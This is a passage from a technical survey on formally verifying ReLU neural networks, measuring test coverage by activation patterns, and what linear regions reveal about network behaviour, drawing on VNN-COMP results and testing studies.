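Much of the running time goes into linear programs that determine which neurons are undecided. Bak and colleagues avoid many of these by replacing P with a surrounding box, on which a simple sum gives a neuron's smallest and largest possible values. If both have the same sign, no linear program is necessary. With this and other improvements, a laptop checked four properties on all 45 networks, and the slowest of these 180 tests took 408 seconds. Some individual results were:

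| Test | Paths | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 9, one network | 338,600 | holds | 88 seconds |
| Property 2, one network | 484,555 | holds | 655 seconds on a single thread, about 15 seconds on a 48-core server |
| Property 7, one network | hundreds of millions | violated | 5,948 seconds |

An earlier implementation took 12,576 seconds for property 9, although it explored the same number of paths. The number of regions therefore only partly determines how long a proof takes. Property 7 was much harder because it covers the entire input space instead of a small box.

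Showing that a network violates a property does not require listing all its regions. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) move from one region to its neighbours and stop at the first violation. On two ACAS Xu networks that violate a property about approaching aircraft, their method took 0.01 seconds, while an exact layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. On two networks that satisfy the property, their method was about half as fast as the layer-by-layer method, since both had to cover the whole input set.

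Vincent and Schwager also use the regions to answer questions about long-term behaviour. They combined a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images with networks that model the camera and the aircraft's motion. The combined ReLU network maps the aircraft's position and heading to their values a fifth of a second later. It has 93,298 regions in the range they studied, and computing them took 44 hours. In each region, they then solved Mx + c = x to find states that don't change between steps. They found three, two of them stable, and worked backwards to find starting positions from which the modelled aircraft is certain to settle into one of the two. A list of regions is particularly useful here because the network repeatedly acts on its own output.

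### Few inputs and many neurons

Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, examined how the cost of such proofs grows with the size of the network. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons, they give an algorithm that visits every region and solves linear programs there. If d stays fixed, its worst-case running time grows like

N^(d+2)

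times the cost of one linear program. With five inputs, this factor is N^7, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies it by 128. This is steep but polynomial. For an image with 784 inputs, the factor is N^786.

They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum of each of several groups of affine functions and then the maximum of these minima. Such networks can represent any continuous piecewise linear function, but they may need many more neurons. A lattice network has to store each affine function separately, so it would need 1,024 of them to reproduce ten copies of T, which have 20 neurons in total. The result does not make deep networks easy to verify, because translating one into a lattice network can make it exponentially larger.

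Bak and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete if the number of inputs can grow. More precisely, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. It is in NP because a single linear program can confirm a violation once its activation pattern is known. The proof that it is NP-hard encodes a logical formula in a network with one input per variable, much like the proofs that counting regions is hard.

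The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) uses such networks to test verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables each. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know which ones, so they can tell whether a verifier's answers are right.

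### Bounding many regions at once

Where possible, most current verifiers compute bounds on the output that hold for many regions at once instead of listing each region. They divide the problem only if these bounds are too loose to prove the property.

The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest values each neuron can output. For T with x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5. Since T is twice the first minus four times the second, it lies between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that T ≤ 1. T could equal 2 only if the first output were 1, which happens only at x = 1, and the second were 0, which happens only for x ≤ 0.5.

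Program analysers that merge paths lose information in the same way. In Watson and McCabe's fragment, the first if-statement raises the variable a by 0 or 1, and the second lowers it by 0 or 1. An analyser that merges the two outcomes after each if-statement calculates a total change in a of between −1 and 1. It avoids listing the four paths, but it cannot prove that a never falls, because merging discards the connection between the two conditions. PyRAT, one of the verifiers in the competition, is based on abstract interpretation, a general theory of such approximations.

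A more precise method keeps x in the formulas. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output satisfies

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope a between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. For T, we need an upper limit on the first neuron, which is (x + 1)/2, and a lower limit on the second, which is a(x − 0.5). Together they give

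T(x) ≤ (x + 1) − 4a(x − 0.5)

We can choose any slope a, and a = 0.25 is the best choice because x then cancels out, leaving T(x) ≤ 1.5. This bound holds in all three regions, but it is still too weak.

We now split the first neuron. If it is off, x lies between −1 and 0, the second neuron is off too, and T is 0. If it is on, x lies between 0 and 1 and the first neuron's output is x. The upper limit becomes 2x − 4a(x − 0.5), which equals 1 when a = 0.5. This proves the property with two cases instead of three, because we did not split the second neuron. In a large network, leaving 20 neurons undecided can save up to 2^20 cases.

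The verifier α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It adjusts slopes like a automatically, handles many cases at the same time on a graphics processor, and includes the conditions from earlier splits in its limits. Other tools combine bounding and splitting differently:

- PyRAT can split the input box instead of the neurons, which it does for smaller networks.
- NeuralSAT borrows a technique from solvers for logical formulas, which record combinations of choices that led to a contradiction so as not to try them again.
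- NNV first looks for a counterexample by running the network on sample inputs, then computes rough limits, then tighter ones, and turns to exact star sets only if these fail.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also lists SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes bounds but never splits the problem into cases. It came ninth out of 13. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

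Whether bounding or enumeration is faster depends on the property. One ACAS Xu property requires an output to stay below 1,500, and in one of the networks that output never reaches 1. Neurify, a verifier based on bounding, proved the property for that network in 0.1 seconds, while Bak and colleagues' enumeration took 10 seconds. When the bounds have to be tight, bounding needs many rounds of splitting, which can take longer than direct enumeration. On property 9, Neurify took 393 seconds and the enumeration took 88.

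### The networks in the competition

The VNN-COMP reports show what size of network researchers now try to verify:

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Input numbers | Inputs that the property covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of distances, angles and speeds |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to a test image |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | a square from −2 to 2 |
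| Generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | small ranges of a distance and four random numbers |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition. A tool that runs out of time on a test scores zero for it, so the competition can include networks that no tool can verify. The 2026 competition allowed six hours for the 18 VGG-16 tests, an average of 20 minutes each.

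For images, the property usually concerns a small box of inputs around a single picture. In one benchmark, each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture may change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and the classifier must still give the same answer. A proof covers only the box around one picture, so each picture needs its own proof.

Restricting the inputs to such a box makes verification easier because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the box, so they never need splitting. Bak and colleagues could list all paths for some image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs when the changes to the inputs were small enough. They still consider enumeration the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large.

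Bounding doesn't depend on linear regions. α,β-CROWN can also compute bounds for smooth functions such as sine, and the benchmark with changes of 1/255 uses small vision transformers, which are not piecewise linear.

### Networks with fewer undecided neurons

A network is easier to verify if few of its neurons are undecided, and training can affect how many are. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) review several methods in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*. A common one adds a penalty for large weights, which tends to leave more neurons always on or always off. Others directly penalise neurons that can switch. Dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, can leave more neurons undecided because it leads the network to store the same information in several places.

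Plate and colleagues' own method changes a network after training. It runs the network on a large sample of inputs and then proceeds as follows:

1. Find neurons that are off for at least 90% of the sample. If a limited change to the bias would turn such a neuron off for the whole sample, make that change and delete the neuron.
2. Merge neurons in the same layer whose outputs are nearly proportional to each other.
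3. Find neurons that are on for at least 90% of the sample, and shift their biases in the same way so that they are always on.

After each change, the method adjusts the next layer's biases to correct for the average error. In an example with two hidden layers and random weights, the three steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then to 65, then to 44, while the output stayed almost the same.

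Their purpose was optimisation, not verification, but both can use the same mixed-integer programs, with one on/off variable per neuron. In their largest test, three networks modelled chemical processes in a plan for producing aviation fuel. Region reduction cut the time needed to find the cheapest plan by 40 to 50%, and the solutions differed from the reference by less than 1%.

However, the reduced network is a different function, so a proof about it does not automatically apply to the original. The two may differ more on inputs outside the sample. An engineer would have to either use the reduced network itself or prove a limit on how much the two differ.

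A tool called ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. It rewrites them so that neurons that were always on or always off become undecided, and VNN-COMP uses the rewritten networks as test cases. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on both the function and how it is written as a network.

### Rounding errors

The proofs described so far treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A neuron that adds these numbers and has a threshold of 0.5 could therefore be inactive on one machine and active on another that adds them in a different order. Errors are usually far smaller than this, but they matter if a weighted sum is close to zero or if a property only just holds. For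 example, the proof that T(x) ≤ 1 leaves no room for error at x = 0.5.

One remedy for rounding errors is to round every limit outwards, so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding, mainly because they had no fast solver for linear programs that rounded outwards. It can also help to prove a stronger property, with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. For example, one could prove T(x) ≤ 0.99 instead of T(x) ≤ 1 on a range where the stronger bound is true.

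Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated conditions. As Ladner and colleagues point out, one tool could then correctly prove a property while another received points for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the property. The organisers acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right.

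Verifiers can also have ordinary programming errors. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find with standard search methods. A tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

### Someone has to state the property

A proof also requires a precise description of the inputs and of the acceptable outputs. This is relatively easy for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are physical quantities such as distances and speeds. Even there, a precise property may not be useful. Bak and colleagues find the limit of 1,500 on a single output strange, because the system compares the outputs and uses only their relative sizes.

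Nobody can write down inequalities that hold for every photograph of a pedestrian and for no other picture. Small boxes around known pictures can be used instead, but they leave out most of the changes that matter in practice, such as a different viewing angle. Some benchmarks therefore use a second neural network to generate the images. In one, the generator slants handwritten digits, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier recognises every digit the generator can produce within a certain range. The proof covers realistic distortions only to the extent that the generator reproduces them correctly.

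Language is harder still. In the safeNLP benchmark, a classifier with 128 hidden neurons has to decide, for example, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human, a question the chatbot should answer truthfully. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's designers took such a question and made variants by changing letters, replacing words and having a language model rephrase it. Another network turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The proof has to show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing these lists.

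The box only roughly approximates the set of all sentences with this meaning. It may leave out a rephrasing that nobody thought of or include a sentence with a different meaning. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

Some properties compare a network's outputs with each other or with another network's outputs, which avoids the need to describe the world. For example, a network that estimates how many database entries match a query should not give a lower estimate when the query becomes broader. Another such property is that a compressed network always gives the same answer as the original. Version 2.0 of the competition's language for stating properties, released in 2026, can express these comparisons directly. These properties are easier to state because they require only consistency, but two networks that agree on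 every input can both be wrong.

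## Using activation patterns to measure how thoroughly a network is tested

Engineers cannot prove properties of most large networks over all inputs, so they test these networks on a limited number of inputs and must judge when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, they often measure code coverage, the share of a program's parts that the tests run. A test cannot reveal an error in a line it never runs, so the lines that no test has run show where tests are missing. Since 2017, researchers have proposed similar measures for networks, based on which neurons the tests turn on.

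### Lines, branches, conditions and paths

Watson and McCabe's fragment adds 1 to a variable if x > 0 and subtracts 1 if x > 10, although it should leave the variable unchanged. Three common kinds of coverage require different tests:

| Coverage | Requirement | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Line | every line runs at least once | x = 20 |
| Branch | every if-statement takes both outcomes | x = −5 and x = 20 |
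| Path | the program follows every feasible path | x = −5, x = 5 and x = 20 |

Only x = 5 exposes the error, so only path coverage is certain to find it here.

Another kind, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), concerns if-statements that combine several conditions, such as "if A and B". Aviation standards require it for the most critical aircraft software. For each condition, the tests must include two cases that differ only in that condition and have different overall outcomes. For "A and B", three tests are enough: both true, only A true and only B true.

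### Three measures for networks

Code coverage reveals little about a network, because the same matrix multiplications run for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore proposed neuron coverage. For a test set S and a network with N neurons, it is

NC(S) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in S) / N

With t = 0, a ReLU neuron counts as covered once it has been on. Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1, and can then use a higher threshold, such as t = 0.25.

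This is similar in some ways to line coverage. If a neuron is off in every test, the network multiplies that neuron's outgoing weights by zero, so the tests cannot detect an error in those weights.

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC to networks. One of their four criteria, sign-sign coverage, considers every pair of neurons (a, b) with b in the layer after a. Two tests cover the pair if a is the only neuron in its layer that switches between them, and b switches too. The measure is

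SS(S) = (number of pairs that two tests in S cover) / (number of pairs)

The match with MC/DC is loose because the other neurons in a's layer may change their outputs without switching on or off, and those changes, rather than the change in a, may make b switch.

Pattern coverage is the true counterpart of path coverage:

PC(S) = (number of different activation patterns in S) / (number of feasible patterns)

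If we test the two-neuron function T at x = −1 and x = 0.75, both neurons are off for the first test and on for the second, so neuron coverage is 2/2, or 100%. Pattern coverage is 2/3, or 67%, because neither test falls between 0 and 0.5, where only the first neuron is on.

Because of this gap, tests that achieve full neuron coverage can miss an error. Suppose that the output weights were 2/3 and 0 instead of 2 and −4. The network would still give the correct outputs for both tests, 0 and 0.5, but at x = 0.5 it would output 1/3 instead of 1. A third test at x = 0.25 would reveal the error.

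Sign-sign coverage needs at least two layers, so we can use two copies of T in a row:

| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | off, off | off, off |
| x = 0.4 | on, off | on, on |
| x = 1.5 | on, on | off, off |

Between each test and the next, exactly one first-layer neuron and both second-layer neurons switch. The three tests therefore cover all four pairs but only three of the six feasible patterns.

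### Too easy or out of reach

The number of targets differs enormously between the measures. For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, it is:

| Measure | Targets |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 192 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 8,192 |
| On/off combinations along every route of one neuron per layer | 2,097,152 |
| Pattern coverage | up to 2^192 |

In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with just two images, because most of its neurons are on for most inputs. They also found wrong answers that appeared only after coverage had reached 100%.

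Full pattern coverage is impossible for networks of this size, because 10,000 tests reach at most 10,000 patterns. If all 2^192 patterns are feasible, that is about one in 6 × 10^53. In the first layer alone, which has 2^64 patterns, the tests reach at most one in 1.8 × 10^15.

The measure is also poor at comparing sets of test images. Two images rarely share a region, so the measure mostly reflects how many images are in each set.

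Researchers have proposed many measures between these extremes. One of them, k-multisection coverage, takes the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data, divides it into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. With k = 1,000, the network above has 192,000 sections to reach. Boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons outside their ranges.

### Steering a test into a new region

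Testers can also search for inputs that raise coverage. Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", alters the path condition of a real input to find one that takes a different path. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the method for networks. To turn on a neuron that has been off in every test, a tool can proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on a real input and record its activation pattern.
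2. Write down the linear inequalities that keep all neurons in earlier layers, and all other neurons in the target's own layer, in their present states. The target neuron's weighted sum is then an affine function of the input.
3. Add the condition that this weighted sum is positive, and leave the neurons in later layers free.
4. Solve a linear program for the closest input that satisfies these conditions.
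5. Run the network on the new input and add it to the tests.

Suppose the only test for T is x = 0.25, where the first neuron is on and the second is off. To turn on the second neuron, the tool keeps the constraint x > 0 and replaces x ≤ 0.5 with x > 0.5. The solver might return x = 0.51, which raises neuron coverage from 50% to 100%. If the tool had started at x = −1, the constraints would have been x ≤ 0 and x > 0.5, which no input satisfies, so it would need a different starting input or target.

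The new input also needs a correct answer to compare with the network's output. Tools usually keep the change small, on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. If the network's answer changes, it has made a mistake, and the new input is called an adversarial example. Most studies of coverage count adversarial examples as faults.

A network can make such a mistake inside a region that the tests have already covered. Gopinath and colleagues ran a classifier with 30 hidden neurons on an image of a 3 and collected the path condition. They then left one pixel free, fixed the other 783, and used a solver to look for a value that would change the answer but not the activation pattern. Turning one particular pixel black made the network classify the image as an 8. Adding this image to the tests would not have raised pattern coverage, so even full coverage does not guarantee that tests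 find every fault.

According to the 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, concolic methods for networks still focus on the activation of individual neurons, and this gives a shallow description of a network's behaviour.

### Early evidence that coverage finds faults

Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage measures how thorough tests are much better than code coverage does. They found that the 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers, suggesting that these tests left parts of the networks unused. Later researchers reported that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage, and took this as evidence that coverage reflects a test set's ability to find faults.

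However, adding any new inputs can raise coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, demonstrated this with an image classifier and k-multisection coverage:

| Test set | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 other ordinary images | 64.50% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.83% |

The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones. To remove the effect of test-set size, Chen and colleagues compared equally large test sets with different shares of adversarial examples, using nine combinations of network and dataset. Neuron coverage and its variants generally had no more than a weak positive correlation with the share of adversarial examples or wrong answers.

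Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) had already concluded from a preliminary study, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, that earlier studies probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage. Adversarial examples turned up throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, whereas natural inputs were very sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial examples is therefore likely to find some wherever it looks.

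### What happens when testers force coverage up

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard methods for creating adversarial examples. To raise coverage, they added a term that rewards more even activity among the neurons in a layer. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks with 478 to 563,210 neurons.

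They calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network for each combination of network, method and threshold, using four thresholds. Only 2 of the 64 combinations had a strong positive correlation (at least 0.7), and 33 had a negative correlation. Both strong positive correlations came from the same network and method. At the same thresholds, the other method gave weak negative correlations for that network.

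The average share of successful attacks fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% with the term at its greatest strength. Some decline is unsurprising, because the method optimised for two goals at once. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against maximising coverage than against using coverage to compare existing test sets.

Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the network's classifications less varied. In one test, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 images with equal numbers of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as 8, probably because images of an 8 already covered more neurons than those of other digits.

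They also point out that full neuron coverage only requires every neuron to turn on, which a single pattern can achieve. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, one photograph of a vehicle beside a stop sign covers both neurons. The tests may then never include a stop sign on an empty road.

Ordinary software has a similar problem, since researchers have also questioned whether code coverage correlates strongly with the ability to find faults.

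### Measures based on routes or training data

One response was to examine combinations of neurons that matter for a decision. *NPC* (2022) proposed neuron path coverage, which describes a network's decision logic as paths of neurons. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that test sets covering more "critical pathways" had significantly higher failure rates in every network it examined. This result is more encouraging, but it applies to paths the method had identified as critical, not to activation patterns in general.

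Other measures compare the tests with the training data. Surprise coverage scores how unusual each test's neuron outputs are compared with those for training examples, divides the range of scores into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one version of this measure had at least a moderate correlation with faults for more than half of the combinations. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found a positive correlation between the same version and the number of faults in only 3 of 30 configurations.

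Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed NLC, which adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, individually and together, over the test set. It uses no thresholds or sections. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower such a measure. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with values of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set checks everything the smaller one did.

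Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5, and starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42% in experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Pattern coverage has none of these defects, but its maximum cannot be reached.

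Kim and colleagues also question the use of faults to judge coverage. A test set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested, so its coverage should be low. A weak correlation with faults therefore does not prove that a coverage measure is useless. The measure's supporters still have to show that the parts it counts as untested are worth testing.

### Language models

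Most of this research used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models released between 2018 and 2023, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They left out measures based on combinations along routes through the network because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

To separate the effect of errors from that of new inputs, the experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that the model still classified correctly or 5,000 that it got wrong. In one example, the model's classification was still correct after "How" was changed to "Htow", but wrong after "medicine" was changed to "medicwne".

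The texts that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more, on average, than the harmless ones. For models like BERT, boundary coverage rose by 19.8 points with the texts that caused errors and 19.3 with the harmless ones. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 did not rise, because the original texts had already covered every neuron in BERT.

Coverage helped a little when used to choose which texts to alter further. Of 10,000 randomly altered texts, 1,589 caused errors, compared with 1,604 when neuron coverage guided the choice and 2,045 when three measures guided it together.

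The measures were better at recognising varied test sets. In 30 of 33 comparisons, coverage rose as expected when Ren and colleagues added more texts from one category, and rose more when the added texts came from a second category. In 26 of 33, coverage was higher for a varied set of texts than for sets made up of a few texts and many slightly altered copies. Kim and colleagues criticise the second kind of comparison because inputs that look like near-copies to a person can produce very different activity inside a network.

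## What a region does and does not say about behaviour

Coverage measures based on activation patterns treat each new pattern as new behaviour to test. Treating each new path this way is often reasonable for ordinary software, because a program path usually corresponds to a situation that a person can describe. If a payroll program follows the path for an employee under 18 who worked a night shift, anyone who reads the path condition learns what the case is and how the program handles it. A set of inequalities and the formula Mx + c describe an activation region just as exactly, but it is less clear that they explain what the network does.

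### How regions differ from program paths

A programmer usually writes a branch because two cases need different treatment, but neurons' switches divide the input space into regions even before training, when the weights are random. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, trained networks with two inputs and two layers of 30 neurons to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. Training reduced the average number of regions from 2,432 to 1,915 and raised accuracy from 50%, no better than guessing, to 94%.

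Programs can also jump. A program can return 0 for x ≤ 10 and 1,000 for x > 10, whereas the formulas of two neighbouring regions agree on their shared boundary. Suppose that the two regions differ only in the state of one neuron with weighted sum z(x), and that each unit of this neuron's output changes the network's output by u. The two formulas then differ by

u · z(x)

which is zero at the boundary and grows gradually beyond it. For T, the second neuron has z(x) = x − 0.5 and u = −4, so the formula changes from 2x to 2x − 4(x − 0.5) at x = 0.5. If u were −0.001 instead, there would still be two regions, but the slope would only change from 2 to 1.999.

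Classifiers do jump, because their last step picks the class with the highest output. As Schlüter and colleagues point out, a ReLU network cannot represent this step, so it has to come after the network. The jump is usually not at a region boundary. Suppose we turn T into a classifier that answers "yes" if T(x) > 0.5 and "no" otherwise. The answer changes at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, each inside a region, and stays the same at the region boundaries 0 and 0.5. The region between 0 and 0.5 therefore contains inputs with both answers, and the "yes" inputs spread over two regions. Gopinath and colleagues give an example with real images. Their network classified an altered image of a 3 as an 8, although the alteration did not change the activation pattern.

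The region's formula therefore determines the answer, but the activation pattern alone does not. The formula also gives the exact effect of a small change to any pixel. However, it holds only within the region, and in the small digit classifiers that Hanin and Rolnick measured, the nearest boundary was typically less than 0.01 away.

### Many regions with nearly the same formula

If most boundaries change the formula only slightly, a network can have many regions and still compute a nearly linear function. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two image classifiers, VGG8 and ResNet18. The researchers took 1,024 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and shifted each one in steps around a circle of radius 4 pixels. They then joined the shifted copies with straight segments to form a closed path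 through the space of images.

They counted the regions along each path and measured how far the network's outputs departed from straight lines. For each segment, this "absolute deviation" is the area between the output and the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. If the number of regions measured nonlinearity well, paths with more regions would also have a larger deviation. The rank correlation between the two would be 1 if they put the paths in the same order and around 0 if they were unrelated. It was only between −0.15 and 0.27, including in tests on the related dataset CIFAR-100.

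Gamba and colleagues then changed the training in ways that should make the learned function less smooth. One was to add noise to the labels. Another was to leave out data augmentation, the practice of also training on altered copies of the images. The table gives the share of paths on which each measure rose:

| Change in training | Network | Larger deviation | More regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels | VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
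| 20% noisy labels | ResNet18 | 100% | 95% |
| No data augmentation | VGG8 | 98% | 66% |
| No data augmentation | ResNet18 | 100% | 3% |

With noisy labels, VGG8 thus learned a more uneven function with fewer regions along the paths.

The two measures also diverged when Gamba and colleagues widened ResNet18. The number of regions kept rising with width. The deviation rose until the network was just wide enough to fit all its training labels, including the noisy ones, and then fell along with the error on test images. The widest network was four times as wide as the one at this peak, and it had more regions but a smoother function. They conclude that its neighbouring regions had become more alike.

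Absolute deviation measures how far a function strays from a straight line, but not how often. On the interval from 0 to 1, applying T once and applying it ten times in succession both give a deviation of 1/2, although the first function has two linear pieces and the second has 1,024. The experiment is good evidence that counting regions is a poor way to measure nonlinearity, but absolute deviation does not fully measure it either.

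*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) treats the weights of each region's affine function as a point in space and groups nearby points. For networks trained on MNIST, except a ResNet, as few as one or ten group centres preserved much of the accuracy. MNIST is an easy case because a single affine function can classify most of the digits correctly. Still, Plate and colleagues relied on the same kind of redundancy to remove regions from a network with almost no change in its output.

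### Counting only the decision boundary

Piwek and colleagues argue that the complexity of a classifier lies in its decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. For a ReLU network with two classes, this boundary consists of flat pieces. Each region contains at most one piece, because the network is affine within a region and an affine function is zero along a single hyperplane.

To find the pieces, they write the network as a difference F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of several affine functions. The decision boundary is where F = G. For the classifier based on T, which answers "yes" when T(x) − 0.5 is positive, we can use

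F(x) = max(0, 2x)

G(x) = max(0.5, 4x − 1.5)

The largest of the four functions is 0.5 up to x = 0.25, 2x from there to x = 0.75, and 4x − 1.5 after that. The first and last belong to G and the middle one to F, so the answer changes at 0.25 and 0.75. The method ignores places where the largest function changes but the group does not.

These are the results for the spiral, averaged over ten runs:

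| Training | Boundary pieces | Regions | Accuracy | Robustness to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% | not measured |
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| With random noise on the inputs | 272 | 1,493 | 99.15% | 98.1% |
| With adversarial examples | 259 | 1,241 | 99.35% | 98.9% |

After ordinary training, at least 80% of the regions contained no part of the decision boundary. Training also quadrupled the number of boundary pieces while the total number of regions fell.

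Piwek and colleagues found that networks with fewer boundary pieces were more robust. But on the spiral task, the total number of regions fell by a similar proportion, so this experiment does not show that boundary pieces are the better indicator of robustness. The two counts diverged slightly on an easier task, with points in nine clusters and a network with two layers of ten neurons. Training with noise raised the number of regions from 190 to 216 and lowered the number of boundary pieces from 43 to 41, but that drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

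All of these networks had two inputs, and the method is impractical for large networks. Piwek and colleagues also acknowledge that the count does not measure how long the pieces are or how they are arranged.

### One image per region

A program path is useful as an explanation partly because many inputs follow it. To find out whether this holds for regions, He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, counted how many regions the images in a dataset occupy. If n images fall into m regions, their redundancy ratio is

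(n − m) / n

The ratio is 0 if every image has its own region and close to 1 if the images share a few regions. It was almost 0 for various standard networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists two further studies with the same finding for sufficiently expressive networks. Describing these networks region by region is like reading a program that has a separate branch for every customer in its database.

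Very narrow networks are an exception. With one small hidden layer, the ratio on MNIST was close to 1. It has to be when there are few patterns to share, and three neurons allow at most eight patterns for 60,000 training images.

The ratio was also above 0.8 for random inputs to networks trained on MNIST. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves those further away largely unchanged. Another possible reason is that they drew the random inputs from a ball of radius 1 around the origin. An image with 100 white pixels on a black background is at a Euclidean distance of 10 from the origin. The random inputs were therefore much closer together than the images, which makes them more likely to share regions.

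Images rarely share a pattern, but images of the same digit tend to have similar ones. He et al. classified MNIST images using only these patterns of on/off neuron states, giving each image the class of the labelled images with the closest patterns. This was 98.6 to 99.5% accurate for five convolutional networks. Grouping the patterns without labels was over 98% accurate for four of the networks but only 70% for the fifth. The patterns therefore contain a lot of information about the class, but it is spread over many regions. This is not very surprising, since the networks were trained to separate the classes.

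According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Craighero and colleagues found that networks often classify inputs in larger regions correctly and inputs in smaller regions incorrectly.

### The polytope lens

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network in terms of parts that each have one meaning, but a single neuron often has several. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the neuron activations in a layer. The value of such a combination indicates how strongly some feature is present.

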